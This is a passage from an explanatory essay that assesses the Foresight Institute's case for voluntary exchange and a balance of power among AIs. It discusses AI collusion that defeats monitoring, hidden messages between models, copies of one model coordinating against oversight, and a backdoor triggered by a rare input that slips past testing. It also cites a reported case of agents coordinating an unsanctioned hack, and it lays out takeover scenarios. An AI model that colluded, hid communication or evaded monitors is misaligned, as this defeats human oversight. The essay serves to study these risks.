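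These are theorems about idealized programs. Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues derived the results mathematically instead of running the searches. Practical attempts to analyse an opponent's code have been less successful. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament, such analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

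If the practical problems are solved, people may be at a disadvantage. DUPOC rewards only opponents whose cooperation it can verify, and Critch and colleagues note that programs with code too tangled to analyse would not benefit. A human brain is even harder to analyse. The Foresight Institute warns that AIs could "out-cooperate" humans because they can make binding commitments, but it also suggests that people could act through readable programs of their own. For example, Alice's program might release her work as soon as Bob's arrives, and Bob could check the code to confirm this. But if Alice uses an AI to write or run the program, she again has to make sure the AI serves her.

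Cooperation between agents can also work against their principals. Maria's agent and a seller's agent might agree on a high price and divide the gain between the companies that run them. Duclaux and colleagues use mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion between AIs that are supposed to check each other. In their experiments, the programs cooperated more when they had more information about one another. So although readable code helps strangers keep agreements, a monitor and the agent it watches may be safer if they know little about each other.

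### Evaluating models without revealing them

Outside evaluators could test an AI before anyone hires it, but companies may not want to show them how it works. The Foresight Institute proposes solving this with privacy-preserving computation. One method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. In an example based on a suggestion by Andrew Trask, Alice sends Bob an encrypted neural network, which he trains on his own data and returns. She decrypts it, encrypts it again with a different key and sends it to Carol, who uses it on her own data. Alice doesn't reveal her network, and Bob and Carol keep control of their data.

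A company would run agreed tests on its own model and send the evaluators only the results. The Foresight Institute connects this to Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", which it describes as interested parties setting standards and holding one another to them, instead of a government enforcing rules. Evaluators and customers could confirm that a model met the standard for a particular use without learning how it works.

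The Foresight Institute says that using such methods at scale would currently be prohibitively expensive, and expects them to start in specialized uses. The evaluators would also need proof that the company had tested the model it sells. And because they would rely on tests without inspection, a model that misbehaved only on one rare input, like the program triggered by 72,374,928, would probably pass.

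## Voluntary exchange as a substitute for shared values

The six techniques help a principal get what she asked for from one agent. They don't explain why a society full of such agents, each serving a different person, should go well for people in general. The Foresight writers answer that society already consists of such requests and already goes reasonably well without a goal of its own. They conclude that people should let AIs join this society, and that an AI's goals matter little as long as it can pursue them only with others' consent.

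### A society without a goal

The argument began in "The marketplace of mind", a short section of *Markets and Computation*. Miller and Drexler wanted to show that a market among programs could become intelligent as a whole, so they separated intelligence from individuality, consciousness and will. An intelligence test measures how well a person achieves goals that an examiner sets. One can test a society in the same way, by the range of goals it achieves for individuals and how quickly and efficiently it achieves them. Their box with a window, described in *Comparative Ecology*, illustrates such a test.

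Miller and Drexler expected some readers to find the idea of an intelligent society absurd. They argued that judging society by its committees and crowds, as critics often do, is like judging a person's intelligence by her intestines. Other critics point to things that individuals can do and groups can't. Miller and Drexler replied that one might as well call Newton stupid because he didn't speak Urdu. That reply is fair for intelligence in general, but a single missing skill can decide a contest.

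The 1988 paper mentions only in passing that a society typically has no goals. In 2017 Peterson and colleagues based their case for society's safety on this point, writing that civilization has a tropism (a tendency to move in a certain direction) but no utility function. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and an agent with one always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Suppose Ann and Ben rate three situations as follows.

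| Situation | Ann's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| X (the present) | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 7 | 6 |
| Z | 6 | 9 |

Ann and Ben would both agree to leave X for either Y or Z. But Ann would refuse to move from Y to Z, and Ben would refuse to move from Z to Y, so neither Y nor Z is Pareto-preferred to the other. Any utility function for the pair would have to rank one above the other or score them equally, which requires weighing Ann's wishes against Ben's. If a move requires both people's consent, Ann and Ben can bargain over the choice between Y and Z themselves.

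Miller and Drexler had already encountered this gap in 1988, when they imagined a compiler that merges several separately owned programs into one faster program. The time saved could leave every owner better off, so all would have reason to agree to the merger. But many ways of dividing the savings would benefit everyone, so the owners would still have to negotiate over which to use.

*Gaming the Future* calls the drift towards such improvements "paretotropism". Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*, a chapter of the online text, argues that people can't align players with very different values on one grand strategy, so they should build a playing field that can handle the differences. But the drift can stall. Once Ann and Ben have settled on Y, they can reach Z only if Ben has something else to offer her. *Exploring Cooperation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses paretotropism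 together with path dependence, the way earlier choices limit later ones.

A paperclip maximizer is dangerous because it values only paperclips. In a society with many goals, people who care about other things can object. Peterson and colleagues compare such a society to AI researcher Marvin Minsky's view of the mind as a set of conflicting parts. A person guided only by hunger would soon die, but hunger and the wish to avoid pain together keep her alive.

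Lacking a utility function isn't enough to make a system safe, though, since a forest fire lacks one too. The safety has to come from people's ability to refuse. For historical evidence that the balance has shifted from involuntary to voluntary dealings, Peterson and colleagues cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2011 account of declining violence. Pinker gives much of the credit to states that took control of the use of force, so the trend shows voluntary dealings spreading where a strong authority backed them.

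### The case against value alignment

Peterson and colleagues object to value alignment mainly because it makes AI safety depend on resolving the oldest disputes in moral philosophy. They also consider AI researchers too similar to one another to represent the full range of human interests. Even Yudkowsky's less ambitious Task AI would require a partial theory of what is good.

The Foresight Institute adds that nobody can predict how an AI's goals will develop. Care for children evolved because it spread the parents' genes, but parents love their children for the children's own sake, so what began as a means became an end. In a large market of specialized AIs, many more means could become ends this way, in minds that have little in common with human ones.

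Popper replaced the question of who should rule with the question of how people could arrange institutions so that bad rulers do little damage. The Foresight writers likewise ask how to prevent a superintelligence with a bad goal from doing much harm, instead of looking for the right goal to give it.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed having an AI work out what people would want if they were better informed, so that its designers would not have to settle ethics in advance. The designers would have fewer ethical questions to answer, but they would still have to decide whose wishes count and how to resolve conflicts between them. The Foresight Institute regards any attempt to combine everyone's preferences in an algorithm as a new form of central planning.

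The complaint is less convincing about the worst outcomes. Peterson and colleagues use the paperclip story to show how hard it is to know what people really want, but everyone already knows that people don't want to become paperclips. The difficulty is getting a machine to act on that preference. This is largely a technical problem, and agreement among philosophers wouldn't solve it.

Popper's advice also assumes that some institution is strong enough to restrain the ruler. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want a single ruling AI to be benevolent because they fear one will arrive whether people want it or not, not because they favour it as a form of government. The comparison with Popper therefore works only if many AIs can restrain one another.

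### Effects on people outside the deal

Miller and Drexler noted in 1988 that programs in a computer needn't pollute or otherwise affect objects that haven't consented. The system's designers decide which objects can affect which. Nobody has that power in the physical world, where even an honest deal made without ill will can harm a third party.

Suppose Nora rents a flat for $1,000 a month and would pay up to $1,400 to keep it. An AI company wants the space for servers and values it at $3,500 a month. It offers her landlord $3,000, and he accepts when her lease ends. The landlord gains $2,000 a month, the company gains $500 and Nora loses $400. The landlord could give Nora $500 a month and still gain $1,500, which would make the change Pareto-preferred, but the rule of consent doesn't require him to.

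If the rule forbade every such loss, any shopkeeper could veto a competitor who might take his customers. But if it ignores losses caused by prices, AIs could outbid people for land and energy without breaking it. Societies have found compromises, such as tenancy laws and planning rules, which they developed for bidders whose wealth and numbers grew slowly. It is unclear how well these compromises would protect people against much richer bidders.

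A rule of consent can also block changes that would benefit everyone. Suppose 100 households could build a flood wall for $10,000, and the wall is worth $300 to each. If they share the cost equally, each pays $100 and comes out $200 ahead. But a household that refuses keeps its $100 and gets the same protection if the others build the wall anyway. If enough households refuse for this reason, nobody builds the wall.

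The dividend algorithm of 1988 dealt with a small version of the free-rider problem by adding a charge to each later use of a shared object. Such a charge doesn't work for a flood wall, which also protects the households that didn't pay. Governments usually solve the problem with compulsory taxes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* identifies compulsion as the method that has historically worked at scale. Forethought hopes that better technology for making agreements will permit voluntary alternatives, but thinks the problem is "surprisingly hard to escape".

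### What each side owns at the start

A voluntary deal leaves each side at least as well off as it expects to be without one. How much more each side gets depends heavily on how well off it would be if the talks failed. Suppose a farmer's crop will be worth $1,000 with water and nothing without it. He keeps all of that if he owns a well, but if his neighbour owns the only well, she can charge him $950 for water, and he will agree because $50 is better than nothing.

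That sale passes the Pareto test, and would still pass if the neighbour's grandfather had taken the well from the farmer's grandfather at gunpoint. The test compares a change only with the situation just before it, so its baseline is whatever distribution of property earlier events have produced.

Ownership determines what counts as voluntary. A robber who says "your money or your life" offers an exchange that his victim prefers to the alternative. People call it coercion because they already believe the victim is entitled to both. Cases are harder when people disagree about entitlements. If an AI that runs a power station cuts off a hospital that won't pay a new price, it might be making a threat or merely declining to trade, depending on what the hospital had a right to expect.

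The proposal therefore can't avoid every disputed moral question, because someone has to decide who may own what and whether an AI may own anything. Legal systems have given corporations the status of persons, which lets them hold property and make contracts. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) separates practical reasons for granting this status, such as accountability, from reasons based on moral worth and autonomy, and finds that neither kind yet justifies granting it to AI. Miller and Drexler's 1988 argument was purely practical. They wrote that there was no moral case for the freedom or dignity of simple programs, and wanted programs to make their own decisions only where prices would lead them to serve the general interest.

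People often agree about boundaries when they disagree about what is good, which supports the Foresight writers' case. Two neighbours with different religions can respect the same fence. Peterson and colleagues also cite the Coase theorem, which says that if ownership is clear and trading costs nothing, trade will lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome regardless of who owned what at the start. But an outcome is Pareto-efficient as long as no further change could help one party without hurting another. That can be true even if one AI owns nearly everything, so people would still need the capital that Peterson and colleagues want to give them.

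People with a poor fallback sometimes protect themselves by refusing unfair offers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often reject a small share even though accepting would leave them richer. Proposers expect this, so they tend to offer more. The tactic works because the proposer also loses from a refusal, but an AI that could easily find another trading partner, or do without one, would lose much less.

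### Whether corporations are superintelligences

Peterson and colleagues claim that civilization has already lived with superintelligences in the form of large institutions, which have diverse interests and deal with one another mostly by consent. They conclude that civilization has coped with them "largely successfully". If large institutions are superintelligences, this record is some evidence about how civilization would cope with more of them. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) likewise described corporations as intelligent artificial creatures that people already live with. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and that working out the rights and responsibilities of people and corporations was more urgent.

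*Corporations vs. superintelligences* presents Yudkowsky's side of the dispute. It is an article on Arbital, a website he used to explain AI alignment. Corporations far outperform individuals on work that many people can do in parallel. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But if Microsoft had tried to beat the world champion at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than to pick its strongest player. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves.

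Arbital considers corporate strategy more like Go than airliner design, and observes that companies often make worse strategic decisions than their smartest employee would. It also lists ways a paperclip maximizer could differ from any company.

| | A corporation | A paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinks no faster than its staff | Could act before people can react |
| Growth | Hires more people, who have to explain things to one another | Could run perfectly coordinated copies or build one larger mind |
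| Self-improvement | Can't redesign its employees' brains | Could rewrite its own algorithms |
| Limits from within | Its managers fear prison, and none of them wants to become a paperclip | Needn't contain anyone who objects |
| Limits from outside | Faces rivals and governments of similar or greater ability | Could outgrow them all |

Bostrom's terminology supports the distinction. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, he reserves "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.

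Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can work only at human speed on tasks they can't divide up. They think the remaining similarities are enough to justify the word when discussing risks. That may be reasonable for civilization as a whole, which can solve more problems than any one person. But it doesn't support the claim about the historical record, because every institution in that record consisted of people, and an order to kill everyone would have had to go through employees who would die too. The record provides almost no evidence about an organization without such employees.

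The record of human institutions is not entirely reassuring either. The Foresight Institute itself suggests that James Madison, one of the drafters of the US Constitution, saw large organizations as superintelligences whose values didn't match those of the people they ruled. The Aztec and Inca states did not survive their encounter with a more powerful civilization. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles observes that people who accept the comparison between AGI and corporations draw very different conclusions from it, including that corporations threaten human values and need much tighter control.

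### Animals and others without a voice

The Foresight Institute compares people's position relative to more powerful minds with animals' position relative to people. It calls people's treatment of animals "atrocities" and blames the lack of arrangements for voluntary dealings between species. Unlike animals, people can set the rules before the more powerful minds exist.

Voluntary exchange has the real advantage of not requiring shared values. But people have no such arrangements with animals, because animals can't negotiate or enforce a refusal, and people could take what they wanted without asking. Consent among the powerful doesn't protect anyone they don't treat as a party. When a landowner clears a forest to grow oil palms, his workers and customers all consent, but the orangutans that lived there lose their home.

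The protection animals have comes mostly from human values. Some people care about cruelty and extinction, and they have persuaded governments to pass welfare laws and create nature reserves. The animals didn't obtain any of this by trading. This is evidence against treating exchange as a substitute for shared values, since the weaker party was safest where the stronger one cared about it.

Human beings can speak, own property and sign contracts, which would make them harder to exclude, but these abilities haven't always protected them. The US Constitution, the Foresight writers' main example of a successful framework, permitted slavery for more than seventy years. Enslaved people could communicate and bargain, but the law treated them as property whose consent wasn't required. Their exclusion served the interests of people with more power.

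### Minds unlike human ones

*Markets and Computation* warned that the success of human markets didn't prove that simple programs could trade, because human traders are intelligent. It said the case for agoric systems "cannot rest on analogy alone". The same caution applies to participants more intelligent than people.

People's dealings with each other probably depend on other human limitations besides their limited ability to fake their motives. A tyrant needs soldiers and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order, whereas an AI might be able to use copies of itself. People also think at roughly the same speed, so the victim of a fraud usually has time to warn others before the cheat defrauds thousands more.

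Persuasion creates a deeper problem. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler distinguished fraud, in which a seller uses false claims to sell something the buyer doesn't want, from an ordinary trade that later turns out to be less than ideal, which they considered acceptable because both sides still gain. But suppose an AI knows Nora well enough to predict which true statements, in which order and at what time of night, will lead her to sell her house cheaply. It makes those statements, and she agrees to sell. The sale passes the Pareto test because each party gained by the standards it held when it signed, even though Nora bitterly regrets it a week later.

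A rule against such sales would need a standard for what Nora would have wanted if she had been calmer and better informed, which is close to the question in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. A society can rely on simpler rules, such as a week in which either party may cancel, and these work reasonably well against human salespeople. They would work less well against an AI that could also talk her out of cancelling.

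### AIs that would still need acceptable values

The Foresight Institute argues that as long as power stays divided and AIs can act on others only by consent, "we need not worry about their goal structure". An AI's wish to survive or acquire resources is harmless if the AI can satisfy it only through cooperation.

The condition is demanding. Suppose an AI would gain *T* by trading and *B* by taking what it wants, and that taking it carries a probability *p* of a penalty *L*. If it cares only about its own goal, it will trade when

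*T* > *B* − *pL*.

If *T* is 15, *B* is 60 and *L* is 150, the AI will trade as long as *p* is above 30%. If the largest possible penalty is 40, it will take what it wants even if punishment is certain. These figures also depend on the AI's goal. An AI that wants to prove theorems might gain little by seizing farmland, while one that wants to turn all matter into paperclips would gain enormously. People can ignore an AI's goal only if the penalty is large and likely enough to deter it whatever it wants, or if secure systems make taking impossible.

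Someone also has to enforce the rules. For physical attacks, Peterson and colleagues proposed in 2017 a network of automatic watchers that would have "an effective monopoly of force" and act immediately against any watcher that malfunctioned. The targets of that force wouldn't have consented to it at the time. The watchers would have to distinguish attacks from legitimate actions and refrain from using force when there was no attack. Under the proposal, they would police one another, which helps if most of them are sound.

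People would probably need AI advisers too, to negotiate for them and to recognize manipulation. An adviser that secretly served the other side would make its client's consent worthless. The client could apply Miller and Tulloh's six techniques to the adviser, but most of them weaken as the adviser becomes more intelligent, so the client would have to rely to some extent on its loyalty.

Small children, people with severe dementia and future generations can't protect themselves by refusing a deal. Human societies protect them through parents, guardians and voters who care about them. If AIs took over much of that work, some AIs would have to care as well, or at least act reliably as if they did.

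These AIs would need narrower and less disputed values than those Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped to give a single ruling AI. They could do without a complete theory of the good, just as a judge can be fair without sharing the tastes of the people in her court and an adviser can honestly help a client whose ambitions he finds foolish. But getting an AI to respect a refusal when it could gain by overriding it is itself a value alignment problem, and that problem is hardest to avoid in the systems that enforce everyone else's consent.

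## Many AI systems holding one another in check

Rules of consent need enforcement, and the Foresight writers want AI systems to provide it by restraining one another, rather than leaving it to a single ruler. Peterson and colleagues trace this idea to Drexler's 1986 remark that AI systems can control AI systems. OpenAI began with a similar hope. Its co-founder Sam Altman predicted in 2015 that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor, much as a mostly good population keeps its bad members in check.

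### Why a small AI would keep the rules

The Foresight Institute argues from each AI's self-interest. An AI that is small relative to the rest of the world needs other participants' help to achieve most of its goals. It therefore gains from rules that let it trade with them, and it expects them to resist if it breaks those rules. Consent becomes a Schelling point, a pattern that participants settle on because each expects the others to do the same.

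A simple model shows why size matters. Let *s* be the violator's share of all power, and let *r* be the fraction of the remaining power whose holders resist. The resisters outweigh the violator when *r*(1 − *s*) > *s*, which means

*r* > *s*/(1 − *s*).

| Violator's share of power | Fraction of the rest that must resist |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 1% |
| 10% | More than 11% |
| 25% | More than 33% |
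| 40% | More than 67% |
| 50% | Not even all of it is enough |

The model leaves out surprise attacks and treats power as additive. But it fits the Foresight Institute's own warning that the expectation of consent can collapse if one entity becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. The same applies to coalitions, so five AIs with 10% each are as dangerous together as one AI with 50%.

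Small AIs might also fail to resist, because an AI has to give something up to resist but benefits if others do it instead. In a world of ten equal AIs, any two could stop a third, but each may wait for another to act.

The AIs would also need a reason to defend human victims. They might do so because they see any theft as a threat to the rule that protects their own property. But they could just as easily settle on a rule that protects only AIs, and self-interest alone gives them no clear reason to prefer a rule that also protects people.

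### Divided powers and the worst outcome

The Foresight writers' model for such a balance is the US Constitution, which they also see as a form of least authority because it gave each official only the power the job required. They think dividing powers is worthwhile even though it makes government slow. Peterson and colleagues say the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years and much of it since. They concede that AI safety is harder, because the Constitution's drafters could draw on long experience of human nature and governments.

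Peter McCluskey questioned the analogy in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the book published on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He pointed out that the Constitution works only because politicians have limited ability to collude. AIs will probably have better tools for cooperation and cooperate more with one another than with people. The branches of a government also consist of citizens who answer to other citizens, so the public keeps some influence even when the branches agree. A balance among AIs might leave people with no such influence.

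The aim of "depessimizing" requires a view about which outcome is worst. One plan might have a 60% chance of a splendid future and a 40% chance of human extinction, while another might lead to a quarrelsome, mediocre future with a 5% chance of extinction. Someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction will choose the second plan, however splendid the first plan's good outcome might be.

The choice is harder when the plans risk different disasters. The edition of the book that McCluskey read treats even the best case of a single world ruler as something to prevent at all costs. He replied that he would much rather live under an AI dictator with Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead, since even Putin shares many goals with other people. If extinction is the worst outcome, a balance of power has to reduce the risk of extinction as well as tyranny, and the constitutional analogy supports only the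 claim about tyranny.

### The answer to a hard takeoff

AI systems can hold one another in check only if there are many of them, and a hard takeoff might leave only one. Bostrom hopes people can choose the first AGI's goal. Peterson and colleagues reply that people able to do that could instead keep the AGI from taking over and spread the technology among many owners.

The first half of this reply is fairly sound. A developer who could give an AGI any goal could make it obey its owner and stay within limits. But then the balance is possible only if the technical part of value alignment has already succeeded. If the developer tries to control the AGI and fails, the AGI takes over, and nobody can distribute anything.

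The Foresight plan still avoids much of the philosophical problem of deciding what an AI should pursue, though not the engineering problem. Bostrom's developer has to choose a goal that will govern everyone's future, while a developer following the plan can let each owner choose their own.

Spreading the technology requires more than control over the machine. The developer would have to give up a lead worth more than anything a company has ever owned, and rival governments would have to trust that they were all receiving the same thing. Someone would also have to hold the first system back while the technology spread, and a hard takeoff might leave very little time to spread it.

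Copying could also prevent AI systems from holding one another in check. If ten developers each built an AI independently, and each AI had a 20% chance of a dangerous hidden fault, the chance that more than half were faulty would be about 0.6%. If all ten were copies of the same AI, that chance would be 20%. Giving the copies different owners and tasks wouldn't remove a fault they shared.

### First strikes and arms races

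The Foresight Institute also argues that trying to build a single ruling AI would be dangerous long before anyone succeeded. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and if one of them believes that a rival will soon have an AI that can take over the world, it has a reason to attack while it still can. The institute calls this first-strike instability.

Let *q* be the probability a government assigns to a rival's takeover, *L* the loss it expects from that takeover, and *C* the cost of attacking first. If an attack would certainly prevent the takeover, the government gains by attacking when

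*qL* > *C*.

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 30, the government gains by attacking once *q* exceeds 30%. Since *q* is only a belief, war could happen even if AGI were impossible. A government that doesn't believe in the takeover may also attack if it thinks its rival is about to. Peterson and colleagues call this a Hobbesian trap.

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Duettmann applied this reasoning to proposals for an international authority over AI. China or Russia might see an American proposal as an attempted takeover, and they would have more reason to stop it by force as it became more credible.

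This is one of the stronger arguments for the Foresight position, because it doesn't depend on what an AI would want. But a world of many AIs faces the same danger whenever one participant seems likely to pull ahead, and outsiders can't easily tell what a rival's laboratory is about to achieve.

Arms races are wasteful even without a war. If two governments each spend $70 billion competing for an advantage worth $100 billion, the winner gains $30 billion, but together they lose $40 billion. Neither can safely stop alone, because the other's weapons threaten it.

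The Foresight Institute replies that competition to build more intelligent systems is harmful mainly because of the violence those systems might make possible. If secure computers and physical defences ruled out violence, a rival's better AI would be a better service to buy. But the race is already under way, and the defences don't exist. The institute also says that the race is better described as economic competition until a military perspective enters. One has already entered, as groups of AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

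Purely commercial competition has risks too. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so safer agents may lose customers. They suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more, but acknowledge that the risk of a complex task is hard to estimate in advance.

### Active shields and the monopoly of force

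Peterson and colleagues want active shields mainly to defend against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. A few people in a small laboratory might build such weapons, and nuclear inspectors' methods wouldn't detect them. A government that watched every laboratory might find them, but it would probably abuse its power. If citizens could also watch the government, they could expose the abuse, but everyone would lose their privacy. Peterson and colleagues therefore prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveal information to people only when something crosses an agreed tripwire.

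The US National Security Agency tried a limited version of this idea in a programme called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could read a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. ThinThread suggests that people can build such limits, but that whoever runs the system can remove them.

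An active shield would use force as well as monitoring. Its "effective monopoly of force" is close to how political scientists commonly define a state. Many parties would own the watchers, but everyone would live under one set of rules and nobody could opt out.

On the podcast, Duettmann objected to a central authority because its top position attracts people who want power, it gives outsiders a single target for extortion, and its mission tends to expand. A network without a commander reduces the first two problems, but the watchers still need a rule for deciding together when to use force, and any such rule involves a trade-off. If 51 of 100 watchers can authorize force, an attacker who corrupts 51 of them controls its use. Requiring 90 makes seizing control much harder, but an attacker could then block any response by corrupting only 11.

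Tomašev and colleagues face a similar problem in their plan for markets of AI agents. They say that enforcement needs some central infrastructure, which powerful people or the AIs themselves might capture and use as a weapon. They call for ways to keep the enforcers accountable but leave the problem open.

Getting an active shield into place would be dangerous too. Engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it, so rival countries could design a shield together and switch it on at the same moment. But the same designs might allow the first country able to build them to attack the others. Peterson and colleagues see "no simple answer" to this problem.

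### AIs that combine against people

McCluskey was also responding to Yudkowsky, who expects that AGIs with different goals would cooperate well enough to function as a single AGI. Even if these AGIs never fought and dealt with one another by consent, they might still treat people as an unchecked government would.

In the ideal version of such an arrangement, the AIs read one another's code, bargain over the future and adopt a shared utility function. If two AIs, A and B, expected to control 60% and 40% of the future, they might agree to maximize

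*W* = 0.6*u*ₐ + 0.4*u*ᵦ,

where *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are how highly each rates an outcome. People's preferences would count only if A or B already cared about them, or if people had enough power to take part in the bargain. This is awkward for the Foresight argument. Peterson and colleagues think civilization is safe partly because it has no utility function, but here a voluntary and Pareto-preferred deal gives one to its most powerful members.

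McCluskey expected the truth to lie somewhere between Yudkowsky's view and the Foresight Institute's, but couldn't tell which was closer. He thought several obstacles would delay a merger, though he didn't know for how long or what people could do with the time. An AI's values may not fit into an explicit function, and one AI may be unable to confirm that another is running the code it shows. AIs of roughly human ability may also be worse than people at predicting one another, because evolution strongly selected people for that skill.

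His analogies show that a balance of power can fail to protect those who aren't part of it. Cats have been very successful at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care, but people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats have no influence over that decision. A better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. Rules of consent among AIs might do equally little for people if the gap in ability became as large.

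McCluskey was less persuaded by the Foresight writers' claim that a shared goal would recreate the failures of Soviet central planning. Companies that give their employees shares bring them closer to a single goal, profit, and may then trust them enough to plan less centrally. A group of AIs with a shared goal could likewise try many competing strategies, so inefficiency would not necessarily bring it down.

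Research shows that simpler systems can learn to collude without anyone instructing them to. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their main real-world example is the German petrol market, where many stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations and by 9% across all areas with competition. A station gains little from cutting its price if its rival's algorithm immediately matches the cut, so both can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

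Advanced AIs could collude through more sophisticated methods, including hidden messages. Copies of one model might collude without exchanging messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing its copy can reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so cooperating is better than defecting. This cooperation would be welcome in an ordinary trade but dangerous if one copy's job were to report the other.

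Many safety methods depend on AIs not cooperating in this way. Developers may have one model search for another's faults or use a trusted model to supervise a more capable one. Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may fail if the models learn to collude undetected. They also say that most research on AI collusion is speculative or limited to simple settings. In a 2026 case outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

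### Many agents from a few developers

The number of AI agents is a poor measure of how widely power is spread. Training an advanced model is extremely expensive but copying it is cheap, so a single developer can run millions of instances of the same model. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, currently train the most capable models. They usually run these models on servers they control, so they can change or switch off agents that serve thousands of different customers.

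The earlier model shows why this is a problem for the balance. If four developers held equal shares of power, any two could together hold half, and the other two could at best match them. Duettmann acknowledges that the world isn't very decentralized today but notes that several centres of power remain.

Whether the concentration lasts depends partly on hardware. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel asks whether the first AGI will need a computer that only a handful of companies and governments can afford. If it does, governments could watch and limit it, but it would have few owners. If it can run on ordinary computers, many people could own it, but nobody could reliably stop it from spreading. Goertzel expects ordinary hardware to be enough, though he has an interest in the answer because he is building a decentralized system designed to run on such hardware.

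Tomašev and colleagues propose measures against agent monopolies, such as taxes on excessive accumulation of computing power and extra inspections of agents that seek power. Someone would have to impose these measures, so keeping power divided still requires an authority strong enough to act against the largest participants.

### Misuse of widely held AI

Spreading AI among many owners creates the opposite danger, because some of them will want to do harm. If each of *n* owners has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one is

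1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a million, the risk per year is 1% with 10,000 owners and 63% with a million. Altman predicted that the good majority would contain the bad actors, but this helps only if the majority can respond before the damage is done.

Duettmann said on the podcast that AI may let far more people develop destructive technologies at much lower cost, and that civilization has so far "muddled through". Her answer is the d/acc approach, in which more people would look for faults with the help of automated tools, and secure designs would limit the damage from any one failure.

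That answer is more convincing for computer attacks than for biological ones, because engineers can patch a program after an attack but can't recall a pathogen. Goertzel, who also favours decentralization, considers this one of the weakest points in his own case. Defenders have to be ahead in every field, since an attacker needs only a temporary lead in one. A group with an AI a tenth as intelligent as the defenders' might still produce a bioweapon and wait out the epidemic in a bunker.

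Goertzel also thinks publishing models for anyone to download isn't enough, because whoever has a copy can remove its safety training and run it alone. He wants systems that draw much of their ability from a shared network, so that a copy cut off from it would be less capable. He concedes that a well-resourced state might rebuild enough of the network's advantage for itself.

### Drexler's specialized services

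Drexler later developed an alternative that relies less on a balance among independent agents. In his model of Comprehensive AI Services (2019), superintelligent abilities come from many AI services, each with limited tasks. One service might design a protein, another check the design, and a third plan how to make it. People could use all of them without creating a single agent that pursues its own goals across the world.

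Drexler's plan includes specific precautions against collusion, which McCluskey found largely missing from the Foresight book:

- Several different systems propose answers to each problem.
- Different critics examine the answers, and any one of them can expose a deception.
- Proposers and critics have independent or opposing objectives.
- Each system handles its task without remembering earlier ones, so it can't build up a relationship with the others.
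- Each system receives only the information its task requires, and little about the wider situation.

If five critics each had a 60% chance of noticing a deception, and their errors were independent, at least one would notice it 99% of the time. If all five had the same blind spots, the chance would stay at 60%. The plan therefore depends on the critics having different blind spots, which is hard to achieve if they all come from the same few developers.

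McCluskey thought the precautions were affordable but doubted that ordinary software developers would pay for them unless many people were worried about collusion. He gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

The market may not favour limited services either. Duettmann said on the podcast that it was unclear whether future systems would be mostly specialized or general, and the host replied that the leading companies were aiming for general systems. However, Tomašev and colleagues note that using the most capable model for every task is expensive, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

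Even if specialized systems prevail over general ones, together they might become something more powerful. Tomašev and colleagues call this possibility a "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent has a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, then combines the results into a financial report that none could have produced alone. A large enough network of such agents might be able to do everything a person can. It could reach that point gradually, without any developer intending it or anyone noticing.

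Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless think such a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because outsiders can observe and regulate transactions between agents more easily than one mind's internal reasoning. Many of their proposals resemble those in the 1988 agoric papers, including reputations, forfeitable bonds and least authority. They add registered owners, human overseers who can intervene, and circuit breakers that slow or halt trading when activity becomes abnormal. But they want every agent to be individually aligned before it enters the market, and treat market rules as an additional defence in case alignment fails. The Foresight Institute, by contrast, hopes that a balance of power will make AIs' goals unimportant.

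## What humans could trade once machines do all work better

Even if the AIs hold one another in check and nobody, human or machine, takes anything without consent, people would still need an income. Most people now live by selling their work, and a rule of consent doesn't oblige anyone to trade with a person who has nothing they want. The Foresight writers suggest that once machines outdo people at every job, people could still offer their remaining skills or their capital.

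### Trading with a better worker

The argument that humans could still trade their skills rests on comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a good if she gives up less of other goods to make it than her trading partner does. She can have this advantage even if her partner is better at everything.

Suppose an AI with a robot body can finish 20 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while Rosa can finish 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is twenty times as fast at designs and five times as fast at repairs. But the AI gives up two designs for each repair it does, while Rosa gives up only half a design. Both therefore gain if Rosa does repairs for the AI and receives between half a design and two designs for each one.

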